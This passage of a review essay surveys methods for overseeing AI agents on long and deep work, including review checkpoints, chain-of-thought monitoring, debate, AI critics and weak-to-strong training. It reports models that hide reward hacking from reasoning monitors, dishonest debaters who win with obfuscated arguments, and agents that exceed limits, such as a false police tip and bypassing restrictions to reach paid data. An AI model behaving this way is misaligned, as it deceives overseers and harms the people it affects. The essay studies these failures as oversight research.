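Users examine plans much more closely than commands. When the agent presents a plan before starting work, users reject it 39% of the time. Some of these rejections will happen because users changed their minds about what they wanted, so the figure doesn't measure how often they catch bad plans. But a plan is a single document that sets the direction of everything after it, and a mistake in it is an early mistake, the kind that did the most damage in Zhou and colleagues' experiment. Whether users can tell a good plan from a bad one still depends on how well they know the subject.

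People also change how they supervise as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that newer users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each action to watching and stepping in. The records don't show which errors these users missed, so they can't establish whether watching and stepping in is safer.

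Human involvement was less common on complex work. Among requests from Anthropic's business customers, 87% of the agents' actions on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on highly complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and that complex tasks may come more often from experienced users. Claude made these classifications without access to any review that customers carried out later.

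The agent can also decide when to stop. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones, and its most common reason for stopping was to offer the user a choice between approaches. Stopping where the agent is uncertain takes little of the user's attention. But the agent has no reason to stop when it is confidently wrong, for example if it mistakes a column of euros for dollars.

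Another option is to stop only before actions that nobody can undo. Anthropic estimated that these made up 0.8% of agents' actions, or about four in a run of 500. Whether stopping is worthwhile depends more on the possible loss than on the time since the last review. Suppose one such action in 1,000 is wrong and a reviewer would catch 80% of the wrong ones. A ten-minute review is then worthwhile if the mistake would do more harm than losing about 208 hours of work. Losing a company's customer records could easily do that much harm, but a badly worded email to one customer probably wouldn't.

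Since August 2026, Anthropic has handed most approvals to an automatic reviewer by default. The reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the study with the testers, and its catch rate didn't fall as sessions got longer. An earlier version did somewhat worse on real cases. It missed 17% of 52 actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a set of code changes hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the history of those changes.

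At a false alarm rate of 0.4%, a run of 500 reviewed actions would contain two wrongful blocks on average. After a block, the agent normally tries a safer approach, and a person takes over the approvals after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. People then see far fewer requests, and those they see are more likely to involve a real problem. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

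### Rewarding steps in training

Developers face a similar choice when they train a model. Outcome supervision gives a 500-step run a single score, which doesn't show which step went wrong. Process supervision scores each step, so it shows where the error is, but it takes far more reviewing. At half a minute per step, a person would need more than four hours to score the run.

In 2022 Jonathan Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared feedback on reasoning steps with feedback on final answers in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, using school mathematics. Both led to about the same share of wrong final answers, and feedback on final answers needed less human labelling. But the researchers needed feedback on the steps, or a learned reward model that imitated it, to make sure that the reasoning behind correct answers was also sound.

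Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI found a larger benefit from checking steps when the problems were harder in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). They trained one model to judge steps and another to judge final results, then had each pick the best of many attempts at competition problems. The model trained on steps picked a correct answer for 78% of the problems, compared with 72% for the model trained on final results. People had labelled about 800,000 steps to train the first model.

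Both studies used mathematics in which a competent person can usually tell whether a step is right. On deeper work, a reviewer may reward steps that only look sensible and discourage a good method they don't recognise. Outcome supervision would let an agent find a proof by a route no expert would have approved, as long as a proof checker accepts the result. Process supervision is therefore less necessary when the outcome can be checked reliably, and more attractive when it can't, which is also when reviewers find the steps hardest to judge.

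Scoring a model's written reasoning carries a further risk, because a model can change what it writes without changing what it does. *CoT Monitoring*, a paper from OpenAI, tested a monitor that read coding agents' chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes before it acts). The monitor caught far more reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task properly, than monitors that saw only actions and outputs. Adding the monitor's verdict to the reward produced better agents when training pressure was light. Under stronger pressure, the agents kept hacking but stopped revealing it in their reasoning.

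Google came across the same problem by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also covered the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

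If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number not mentioned in the reasoning rose from 11 to 46. Someone who tracked only the model's reasoning would have seen fewer signs of cheating and concluded that the penalty was working. In a comparable Google run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, shortcuts were mentioned about as often at the end as at the start, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. The affected run was small and wasn't part of any released model, so the effect may be larger or smaller elsewhere. Google cites the case as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

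Avoiding such penalties may not be enough to keep reasoning informative. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki, 2026) reports that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can make a model better at controlling what appears in its reasoning. Better base models can also do more without writing out any reasoning. Neither finding directly measures how well a monitor would perform, but based on them, OpenAI expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more capable.

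Reviewers can still judge an agent's actions when they can't trust its explanations. Anthropic's automatic reviewer reads the user's messages and the agent's commands but ignores the agent's explanations, partly so that the agent can't persuade it to approve something. It can therefore block a dangerous deletion however the agent justifies it. But a research agent that deliberately chooses the weaker of two plausible experiments does nothing visibly dangerous. Without honest reasoning from the agent, a reviewer would have to know the field well enough to see that the other experiment was better.

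## Methods for overseeing work beyond the reviewer's reach

A checkpoint helps only if the reviewer can judge the work that reaches it. When the work is too long to read or too hard to understand, the reviewer can split it into smaller questions, get help from other AI systems, or both. These methods are hard to test on work that nobody can judge, because nobody would know whether the reviewer's verdict was right. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed a way around this called sandwiching, as Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal describe in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026). Researchers pick a task that experts can judge, give non-experts the help of an AI system, and measure how close the non-experts' verdicts come to the experts'.

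### Splitting the work into parts

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, trained GPT-3 to summarise books, mostly novels, that averaged more than 100,000 words. A program cut each book into passages. The model summarised each passage, then summarised groups of those summaries, and so on until a single summary covered the whole book. People wrote and compared summaries at different levels, but judged each one only against the text the model had worked from at that step. Without the splitting, someone would have had to read the entire book, and each piece of feedback would have cost more than 50 times as much.

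The researchers tested the final summaries by having two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020 and rate summaries of it from 1 to 7. More than 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 and more than 15% scored 5, scores that some human-written summaries also received. On average, though, the model's summaries were clearly worse than the human-written ones.

Whole-book summaries got lower ratings than the summaries at any single step, because errors build up from level to level. Suppose each level keeps 90% of the important points from the level below. A reviewer who compares neighbouring levels sees a good summary every time, but after three levels only 73% of the original points remain. Someone who reads only the top two levels can't tell which points were lost at the lower levels.

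Splitting a text also removes context, as it does when a monitor reads a transcript in chunks. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the main character's hand. The rest of the chapter shows that this is an invitation to dance, but the model had only the passage and reported a marriage proposal. Slowly growing resentment between two characters is even harder to capture, because each sign of it may be too small to include in a chapter summary. Recursive summarisation therefore helps with long texts, but it works less well when the meaning depends on connections between distant parts.

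People might be able to split deep questions too. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposes a training method called iterated amplification. A person answers a hard question by putting simpler questions to several copies of an AI model and combining their answers. The developer then trains the model to give the combined answer directly. In the next round, copies of the improved model can handle harder subquestions, so the person can use them to answer harder questions. If all goes well, the final model's answers approximate those an enormous team of copies of that person would reach.

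For example, a person comparing two designs for a public transport system might ask about usefulness, cost and risks, and then split cost into construction and maintenance. They still have to decide how much extra cost a more reliable service is worth. Splitting the question doesn't resolve disagreements about priorities, like those between the researchers in TASTE.

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five artificial tasks, with a hand-written program splitting the questions in place of the person. One task asked where an item ends up after up to 63 repetitions of the same shuffle. Two questions about 20 repetitions are enough to answer one about 40. The model learned all five tasks almost as quickly as a model trained on correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the program, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of solved examples.

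These experiments show that the training can work when someone already knows how to split the task. The researchers acknowledge that the experiments don't show whether people can split difficult real tasks. The split can be inefficient, since the copies only have to do better together than one copy could alone. But a person who lacks the relevant knowledge may not ask the right questions. A doctor who doesn't know that a heart drug can interact with an antibiotic has no reason to ask about antibiotics. The model could suggest the question, but then the doctor has to trust the model to think of everything that matters.

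### Experts who can only rule answers out

Specialists who don't know the right answer may still recognise a wrong one. For example, a cardiologist may be unable to diagnose a patient but confident that the problem isn't heart disease. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) uses such judgements to estimate an AI system's accuracy on multiple-choice questions that no single expert can answer.

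Each of the *K* options belongs to a different expert's field. For every question, the team picks one expert at random and asks whether the option in that expert's field is correct. A yes supplies the answer, while a no rules out one option. The team then counts how often the AI system avoided the ruled-out option. If the system's answer is wrong, it has a 1 in *K* − 1 chance of being the option the expert ruled out. So if *q* is the share of questions on which the system avoided that option, and *A* is its accuracy, then

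$$1-q=\frac{1-A}{K-1}, \qquad A=(K-1)\,q-(K-2)$$

With four options, a system that avoids the ruled-out option 95% of the time has an estimated accuracy of 85%.

Ruling out an option gives less information than identifying the answer, so the team needs 1 + (*K* − 2)/*A* times as many labels for the same precision. That is about 3.4 times as many in this example, but 71 times with 16 options and 20% accuracy. The formula also magnifies the experts' mistakes. With 16 options, an error of one percentage point in *q* changes the estimated accuracy by 15 points.

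Yin and colleagues compared estimates based only on ruled-out options with estimates based on known answers. The two estimates were 69% and 70% for a set of medical abstracts, and 27% and 22% for an extended set of Japanese financial reports with 16 industries to choose from. The team also used the ruled-out options to guide an automatic search for better agent designs, and the resulting agents beat hand-designed ones on three benchmarks. But the researchers generated the experts' judgements from the known answers, so the results don't show how often real specialists would wrongly rule something out.

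This method makes deep work easier to oversee by letting specialists stay within their own fields. It does little to make long work easier to oversee, because each specialist still has to read the case. It also gives only an average accuracy over many questions, so a doctor can't tell from it whether to trust the AI system's diagnosis of a particular patient. And it needs a fixed list of options, which a research proposal doesn't have.

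### Checking a calculation without repeating it

Computer scientists have long studied how someone with a slow computer can check a calculation by a faster one without repeating it. In *Delegating Computation* (2008), Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum gave a method for calculations written as circuits. A circuit is made of layers of simple operations, and each layer uses the results of the one before. Its size is the total number of operations, and its depth is the number of layers. The time needed to check the calculation grows roughly in proportion to the depth but only slightly with the size, on top of the time it takes to read the input.

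The customer works backwards from the answer, asking random questions that turn the claim about the last layer into a claim about a single value from the layer before it, and so on back to the input. The customer can check a claim about the input directly. The method encodes the layers so that a false claim about one layer almost always leads to a false claim about the layer before it, so a false answer will almost certainly fail the final check.

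Suppose a company wants to count the matching pairs in a database of 10,000 records. That takes about 50 million comparisons, but a circuit can make them all at the same time and then add up the results in 26 layers. Doubling the number of records quadruples the comparisons but adds only two layers. The company then has to read twice as many records, but the rest of the check takes only slightly longer.

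Circuit depth differs from intellectual depth. A program that scrambles a password a million times, each time scrambling the previous result, needs at least a million layers but is easy to understand. The key idea in a one-page proof may take years of training to appreciate, even though a computer can check every line of the formal version at the same time, using few layers.

Delegated computation can make long work much easier to oversee when the calculation is precisely defined. It doesn't help with a contract, where the reviewer has to judge whether each clause is reasonable. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, point out that the central theorems about delegated computation no longer hold when the calculation has to consult a black box, such as a person's judgement. They propose having two AI systems compete. *How to Avoid Debate*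 (2026) instead develops methods for checking a single AI system whose calculation consults a black box.

### Debate

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a safety method in 2018. Two equally capable AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a person or a weaker model decides which one is right. The developer rewards the winner during training. Proponents hope that telling the truth will be the better strategy because a capable opponent can expose a false claim.

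*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large code change. One system writes the code, and its opponent claims that a function returns the wrong value. The first system defends the function by tracing through it, and the opponent challenges a single step, where the code calls a library. They end up disagreeing about which version of the library the company uses, which the judge can look up without reading the rest of the code.

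If the debaters can keep halving the part they disagree about, they can narrow a million steps to one in 20 rounds. This would help with errors that are easy to confirm but hard to locate. In the running-total task, an opponent could point the reviewer to the turn where the model misread a number.

The original theory of debate assumed that the debaters had unlimited computing power. In the 2023 version, doubly-efficient debate, an honest debater needs only slightly more computation than it takes to solve the problem, even against a dishonest opponent with unlimited power. The number of human judgements stays fixed however long the work is. For a contract in which a misplaced comma could cost millions, people would judge the same small number of sentences whether it had ten pages or a thousand. After training, the developer runs the debate without human judges and accepts the first system's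 answer unless the second points out a flaw.

Debate is a nearly ideal way to oversee long work, but it requires the AI system to write out an argument that people could check in full if they had enough time. If a step requires expertise that the judge lacks, the debate can narrow the dispute to that step but can't supply the expertise.

### A flaw that neither debater can find

A dishonest debater may win by making an argument so complicated that nobody can find the error. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that it had arisen naturally in experiments.

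Suppose a dishonest debater claims that 10,403, which is 101 × 103, is prime. The debater divides the possible factors from 2 to 101 into ten ranges and claims that each contains no factor. Nine of these claims are true. The opponent tries every number, finds that 101 divides 10,403, and challenges the range from 92 to 101. The debaters keep splitting that range until the judge has to check only whether 101 is a factor. It is, so the dishonest debater loses.

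Now suppose the number has 600 digits and is the product of two large primes. Both debaters can learn from a fast test that it isn't prime, but they know of no practical way to find its factors. The opponent knows that one of the ten claims is false but not which one. An opponent who guesses has a one in ten chance of picking the false claim in each round, and a one in a million chance of picking it in all six. In almost every case, the debate ends at a true claim and the dishonest debater wins.

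The argument for the 600-digit number isn't intellectually deep. Checking whether one number divides another takes only arithmetic, but there are far too many numbers to try. A judge could easily get the right answer to the original question by running the fast test. The dishonest debater wins by replacing that question with subquestions that neither side can answer.

In prover-estimator debate, proposed in 2025, the prover splits its claim into subclaims. Its opponent, the estimator, no longer has to find the flaw and instead gives the probability that each subclaim is true. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether its estimated probability is too high or too low. The debate continues with that subclaim, and a human judges the final subclaim.

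For the 600-digit number, the estimator can assign each of the ten ranges a 10% chance of containing the smaller factor. The prover can't locate the factor either, so it will probably pick a range without it, where the estimate is off by 10 percentage points. If it splits that range into ten, each estimate will be off by only one point. The prover's reward is proportional to the estimator's error, so it gains little from an argument that it doesn't itself understand. It also does badly at the start, when the estimator uses the fast test to assign a very low probability to the number being prime.

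The protocol assumes that an honest prover knows the answers to its own subclaims and can find a stable way to split the problem. In a stable split, if each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of changing, for some small number ρ. For example, suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. The claim that most studies support the drug still holds even if a sixth of all the studies are flawed. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate that ρ is 4 for this example.

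A proof with 100 necessary steps is much less stable. If each step has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong could be anywhere from 1%, if they are all wrong together, to 100%, if there is always exactly one wrong step. The protocol may therefore reject correct arguments that depend on long chains of reasoning, which are common in deep work. It can still protect against false arguments without stability, because an honest estimator can beat a dishonest prover on average.

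This protection takes a lot of computation. The bound on the estimator's effort grows roughly eightfold with each additional subclaim per round, so the prover can use only a few at a time. The guaranteed reward for honesty can also be tiny. With ρ = 4 and five levels of splitting, it is 1/4,096, while a single judgement in the last round can be worth up to 1. The main theorem in an earlier version was wrong because of a faulty definition of stability, which the researchers corrected in the July 2026 version.

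### What happens when people judge debates

Some early debate experiments let the debaters, but not the judge, read a passage of text. According to a review by Elasky and colleagues, debate often helped in this setting, but the benefit shrank when the judge could read the passage too. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from the debaters quoting the relevant lines, which helps more when work is long than when it is deep.

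Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which one AI system argues for an answer without an opponent. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises several experiments in which judges were less accurate with consultancy than with debate when the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Many of the human judges' errors with consultancy occurred because the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence.

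*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) removed that advantage by hiding nothing from the judges. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific and technological developments, such as the safety of mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Each debater had three turns of at most 100 words. Human judges without expertise in the subject chose between two statements before and after reading the debate. The experiments had 507 human participants in total. Because the debates were short, the judges' main difficulty was their lack of knowledge rather than the amount they had to read.

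Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant gain. With a consultant, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, which could easily be chance. The researchers had arranged for about half the judges to start with a mistaken view of the general topic, which helps explain why accuracy was below 50% before the debate. But judges who started at 41% and then guessed at random would also improve, to 50% on average. The percentages fit a group of 92 judges, and in a group that small, 57.6% isn't clearly better than guessing. Judges did best when several of them combined their answers in a weighted vote, which raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

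Weaker AI models benefited less consistently. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90% as a judge, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, although that drop wasn't quite statistically significant. Adding more AI judges didn't significantly help. When the judges were identical models, those in the minority gave up correct answers more often than wrong ones. When the judges were different models, those in the minority gave up wrong answers more often, which is a reason for developers who use several judges to choose different models.

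Debaters can also exploit human biases. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), some debaters used arguments designed to trigger a bias. Judges sided with the debater using them in 121 (62%) of the 196 such trials where judges wrote comments. Judges who relied on physical evidence tended to be more accurate, but no kind of reasoning protected them from the bias.

These experiments used debate only to judge finished answers. When developers train models on the results of debates, the debaters have many chances to learn what persuades the judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) found that training with debate led to less reward hacking than training in which an AI judge scored one model without an opponent. But Carro and colleagues cite another 2026 experiment in which debate training improved mathematical reasoning while also teaching the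 debaters to exploit their weaker judge.

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes that AI systems work together, instead of debating, to reduce their disagreement to simpler points that a weak judge can check. This exposes the judge to less persuasion. Like debate, the method helps only if the systems can reduce the disagreement to something the judge understands.

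### AI critics

A critic is an AI system that looks for flaws in a piece of work and describes them to the reviewer. William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI showed in 2022 that model-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries. Larger models were better critics, but their own work was also harder to criticise. In 2024, Nat McAleese and colleagues found that critics also helped people find bugs in code written by AI. The critics sometimes reported problems that didn't exist, so they could raise the false alarm rate as well as the catch rate.

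Elasky and colleagues tested whether a critic helps a weaker AI judge. One model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem and argued for it, and a second copy could agree or disagree. The judge saw the problem, the solution and the arguments, and decided whether the solution was correct. The researchers compared this with consultancy, where the judge heard only from the proposer. They scored judges using macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge who approves everything scores badly.

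| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Problems each solves alone (proposer, judge) | Gain in macro-F1 from adding the critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74%, 65% | 7 to 14 points, depending on the prompt |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | 65%, 52% | None |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68%, 59% | None clear |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 63%, 13% | 14 points |
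| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | 61%, 29% | 16 points |

In the three pairings where the critic helped, judges caught 7 to 10 percentage points more of the wrong solutions, with about the same false alarm rate. A consultant tended to make judges more likely to approve both right and wrong solutions. The critic gave judges something specific to check, such as an input that would make the program fail.

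In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. The judges also did less checking of their own. Without a critic, gpt-oss-20B verified the solution in 67–82% of the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed. With one, it did so in 16–31%, and mostly summarised the critique instead. Both problems occurred in the same pairings, so we can't tell which mattered more.

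The critic's first statement accounted for almost all the benefit. Judges who saw further rounds of argument reached the same verdict 94–99% of the time. A developer who wants a finished answer judged can therefore save money by asking for one independent critique instead of a debate.

A critic can help a reviewer with both long and deep work, since it can point to one faulty line in a long program or explain a mistake the reviewer wouldn't have recognised. But these tests used problems whose answers a computer can check. Elasky and colleagues hope the approach will also work for judging research proposals, where a critic might notice a hidden assumption, but they haven't tested that. A critic would also be of little help to a reviewer who can't tell its real objections from invented ones.

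### Training a strong model with a weak supervisor

Weak-to-strong generalisation doesn't help the reviewer judge individual answers. The developer instead trains a strong model on a weaker supervisor's imperfect labels and hopes that it learns the intended task without copying the mistakes. Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in 2023 with small models in the role of human supervisors. They measured the share of the performance gap that the strong model recovered:

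$$\text{gap recovered}=\frac{\text{strong model trained on weak labels}-\text{weak supervisor}}{\text{strong model trained on correct labels}-\text{weak supervisor}}$$

Suppose a supervisor gets 60% of answers right, and a strong model gets 72% right when trained on the supervisor's labels but would get 80% right if trained on correct ones. The strong model has recovered 60% of the gap between the supervisor's accuracy and its own potential accuracy. With a supervisor about as good as GPT-2, GPT-4 typically came close to the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks when an extra training technique reinforced its own confident answers. Ordinary training on the weak labels recovered much less of the gap.

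*EnsemW2S* (2024) improved supervision by combining several weak models. The method trains them repeatedly on data at a human level of difficulty, then merges their predictions token by token into labels for the strong model. This raised performance on both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of data. As with human reviewers, combining supervisors should help most when they make different mistakes.

The approach could make intellectually deep work easier to oversee if the strong model already has the knowledge that the supervisor lacks. However, the model can learn systematic mistakes in the labels, whereas random mistakes give it no consistent pattern to learn. If reviewers always prefer confident answers to correct ones, for example, the model may learn to sound confident. This is hard to detect because the formula requires correct labels, which developers don't have in the cases where they would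 use the method.

### When the AI is much stronger than its overseer

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied how oversight changes as the gap in ability grows. They had language models play games in which a guard tries to oversee an opponent they call Houdini. Each model gets one rating as a guard, *E*_G, and another as Houdini, *E*_H, using the Elo system from chess. The guard's chance of winning is

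$$p=\frac{1}{1+10^{(E_H-E_G)/400}}$$

Equal ratings give the guard a 50% chance, while a rating 400 points below Houdini's gives it a chance of about 9%.

The researchers then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, using scores from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. They assumed that skill at a game stays flat until a model is capable enough to play, then rises in a straight line, and levels off once further intelligence no longer helps, as in noughts and crosses, where two perfect players always draw.

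A developer could also oversee a strong model in stages, using a trusted model to oversee a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Every stage has to succeed, so two stages with a 70% chance of success each have a 49% chance overall. The table shows the estimated success rates with the best number of stages when the last model overseen is 400 points above the first overseer in general ability. At that gap, voters would prefer the stronger model's answers about ten times out of eleven.

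| Game | What the guard has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the correct side after hearing two debaters | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify one hidden enemy among the players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Notice a hidden malicious function in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

Debate has the highest figure, 51.7%, but that is hardly better than chance, since a judge who picks a side at random wins half the time. A more encouraging result is that more capable models were better debate judges on most of the datasets tested. In the backdoor game, more capable attackers won more often mainly because their backdoors were more likely to work. The guard was no more likely to miss working backdoors written by stronger models than those written by weaker ones.

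The games were simple, and the researchers told the models to deceive or escape, which may be very different from a model doing so on its own. The programs in the backdoor game were short solutions to competition problems. The estimates therefore measure the effect of a gap in general ability, but not how much harder oversight would get in a program of 100,000 lines. In January 2026, METR published early tests of how well monitors catch agents that carry out hidden side tasks, and how well agents can evade the monitors.

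### Is oversight mostly a question of cost?

Buck Shlegeris argues in *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* that the main purpose of these methods is to get better oversight from the same amount of human time. Nobody has time to study every action closely, so what matters is how much time a project can give each one.

The number of labels needed for training limits how much expert time each label can get. With 1,000 hours of expert time, a developer could spend six minutes on each of 10,000 actions or four hours on each of 250. Shlegeris suggests that if more capable models learn more from each label, developers may do better to collect far fewer labels and put much more work into each one. Researchers should therefore study cases they can judge with a lot of effort, as well as cases that nobody understands.

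Thorough reviews can also arrive too late, even when a team can afford them, because agents are waiting for approval or the model has changed since it produced the work. Hiring more reviewers can increase the number of reviews, but it won't make a four-hour review of a connected argument much faster.

A researcher who worked on doubly-efficient debate agreed with Shlegeris in the comments and called that work the purest case of the cost problem. The commenter added that obfuscated arguments bring back difficulties that aren't just a matter of quantity. In the prime number example, doubling the budget lets the opponent search twice as many possible factors, which is still a negligible share of them. The fast primality test settles the question with very little computation, but someone has to know that it exists.

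The cost argument fits long work better than deep work. Paying for more hours lets people read more of a transcript, but a few more hours wouldn't have given GPQA's non-experts the knowledge they lacked. A developer can often solve that problem by paying a specialist, so depth is partly a matter of cost too. But when specialists disagree about which research direction is most promising, spending more may not settle the question.

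## The different ways AI systems go wrong on long and on deep tasks

Long and deep tasks make different demands on a reviewer, and AI systems may also misbehave on them in different ways. During a long session, an agent may stop following a rule it received at the start. On a deep task, a model may give an answer that reviewers are likely to approve, whether or not it is right, because it learned to do so in training. If these are the typical problems, reviewers should check long sessions for broken rules and deep work for convincing errors.

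### Rules that fade over a long session

An agent usually receives its rules at the beginning and may then work for hundreds of turns. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) tested how well 12 models keep following such rules while investigating a simulated website fault. On the second turn, the model read a file with eight formatting rules. Three required something, such as putting the incident number in every response, and five forbade something, such as bullet points. On a turn between the 5th and the 25th, the user asked for a long report on the incident, and a program checked it against all eight rules.

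Gamage recorded compliance with each rule separately for four of the models. The table shows how often their reports obeyed the ban on bullet points. Each figure is based on 30 sessions.

| Turn on which the user asked for the report | Mistral Large 3 | Qwen 3.5 | Nemotron 120B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 73% | 60% | 77% | 100% |
| 10 | 53% | 37% | 43% | 100% |
| 16 | 33% | 27% | 60% | 100% |
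| 25 | 20% | 10% | 63% | 100% |

Mistral, Qwen and Gemma included the incident number in all of these reports. Gamage concludes that compliance with prohibitions fades while compliance with requirements persists, but most of the decline is in this one prohibition. The only other large drop was in Mistral's compliance with the ban on code blocks, from 100% to 53%. The models almost always obeyed the bans on the first person and on the word "however". Qwen also broke one of the requirements at every length, leaving a closing tag out of more than half its reports. Gemma barely broke any rule, so the decline isn't inevitable.

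The amount of text seems to matter more than the number of turns. When Gamage added descriptions of 20 cloud-computing tools, about 10,000 tokens, Mistral's compliance with the bullet-point ban on turn 5 fell from 73% to 50%. Gamage attributes this to the rules getting less of the model's attention as other text builds up. Another possibility is that models copy their earlier responses. Copying would help a model keep using a required phrase but not help it keep obeying a ban, because a ban that works leaves nothing to copy. Once the model uses a bullet point, that becomes part of the record too, like the wrong totals that made large models less accurate in the running-total task. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

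It's also unclear how far the result applies to rules that matter. A ban on bullet points is arbitrary, while developers train models in many ways not to reveal passwords. If models also stop following serious prohibitions as a session goes on, a monitor could easily miss it. A monitor that checked only for the incident number would have approved all of Mistral's reports. Checking for bullet points takes no expertise, but someone has to keep doing it late in the session. Gamage suggests repeating the rules before compliance drops below half, which would mean at least every seven turns for Qwen and every ten for Mistral.

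### A false tip to the police

A rule can also fail because it has a gap. In July 2026, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 make up and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had forbidden the model to log in, open an account, buy anything, give personal data or make a destructive submission, but hadn't ruled out filling in forms.

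On 18 July the model came to a police page that had a form for tips about an unsolved homicide. It submitted a tip saying it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page described nobody. The police email system treated the tip as spam, so no detective followed it up. According to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September, 72 days later. The Philadelphia police called the delay unacceptable.

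Anyone who saw the message would have known, even without knowledge of police work or AI, that the model shouldn't have sent it. The misbehaviour lasted because nobody had looked at that run. The case shows that a large volume of records can hide misbehaviour, but it doesn't show that long tasks cause it, because filling in one form takes only a few steps.

Anthropic's report on the tip also described Claude models that exploited software flaws on outside servers and bypassed restrictions to reach paid data. The company turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would catch such behaviour. In an assessment of separate incidents during cybersecurity exercises, Anthropic called Claude's actions misaligned but found that the models had kept trying to solve the exercise they were given and hadn't hidden what they did. If the company's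 judgement of its own models is right, they overstepped their limits to finish the assigned task, not to pursue some other goal. A longer task contains more obstacles, so the chance that an agent gets round one of them improperly should grow with length, as it does for other errors.

### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Some of an agent's errors vary between attempts at the same task, while others recur. A reviewer can often expose the inconsistent errors by running the task again and comparing the results. This comparison doesn't reveal an error that is the same in every run, so the reviewer has to recognise it as an error.

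Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of a model's error is of each kind. They had models attempt the same task many times and split the error into two parts:

$$\text{error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}, \qquad \text{error incoherence}=\frac{\text{variance}}{\text{error}}$$

Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the right one, and variance is how much its attempts differ from one another. An error incoherence of 0 means the model makes the same mistakes every time, and 1 means its mistakes have no consistent direction.

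For programming, the researchers recorded which tests the model's code passed on each attempt. If the code passes a test with probability *p*, the error on that test is 1 − *p*, the squared bias is (1 − *p*)² and the variance is *p*(1 − *p*). Suppose two agents each pass half of a program's tests on average. One always passes the same half, so its error incoherence is 0. The other has an even chance of passing each test on each attempt, so its error incoherence is 0.5.

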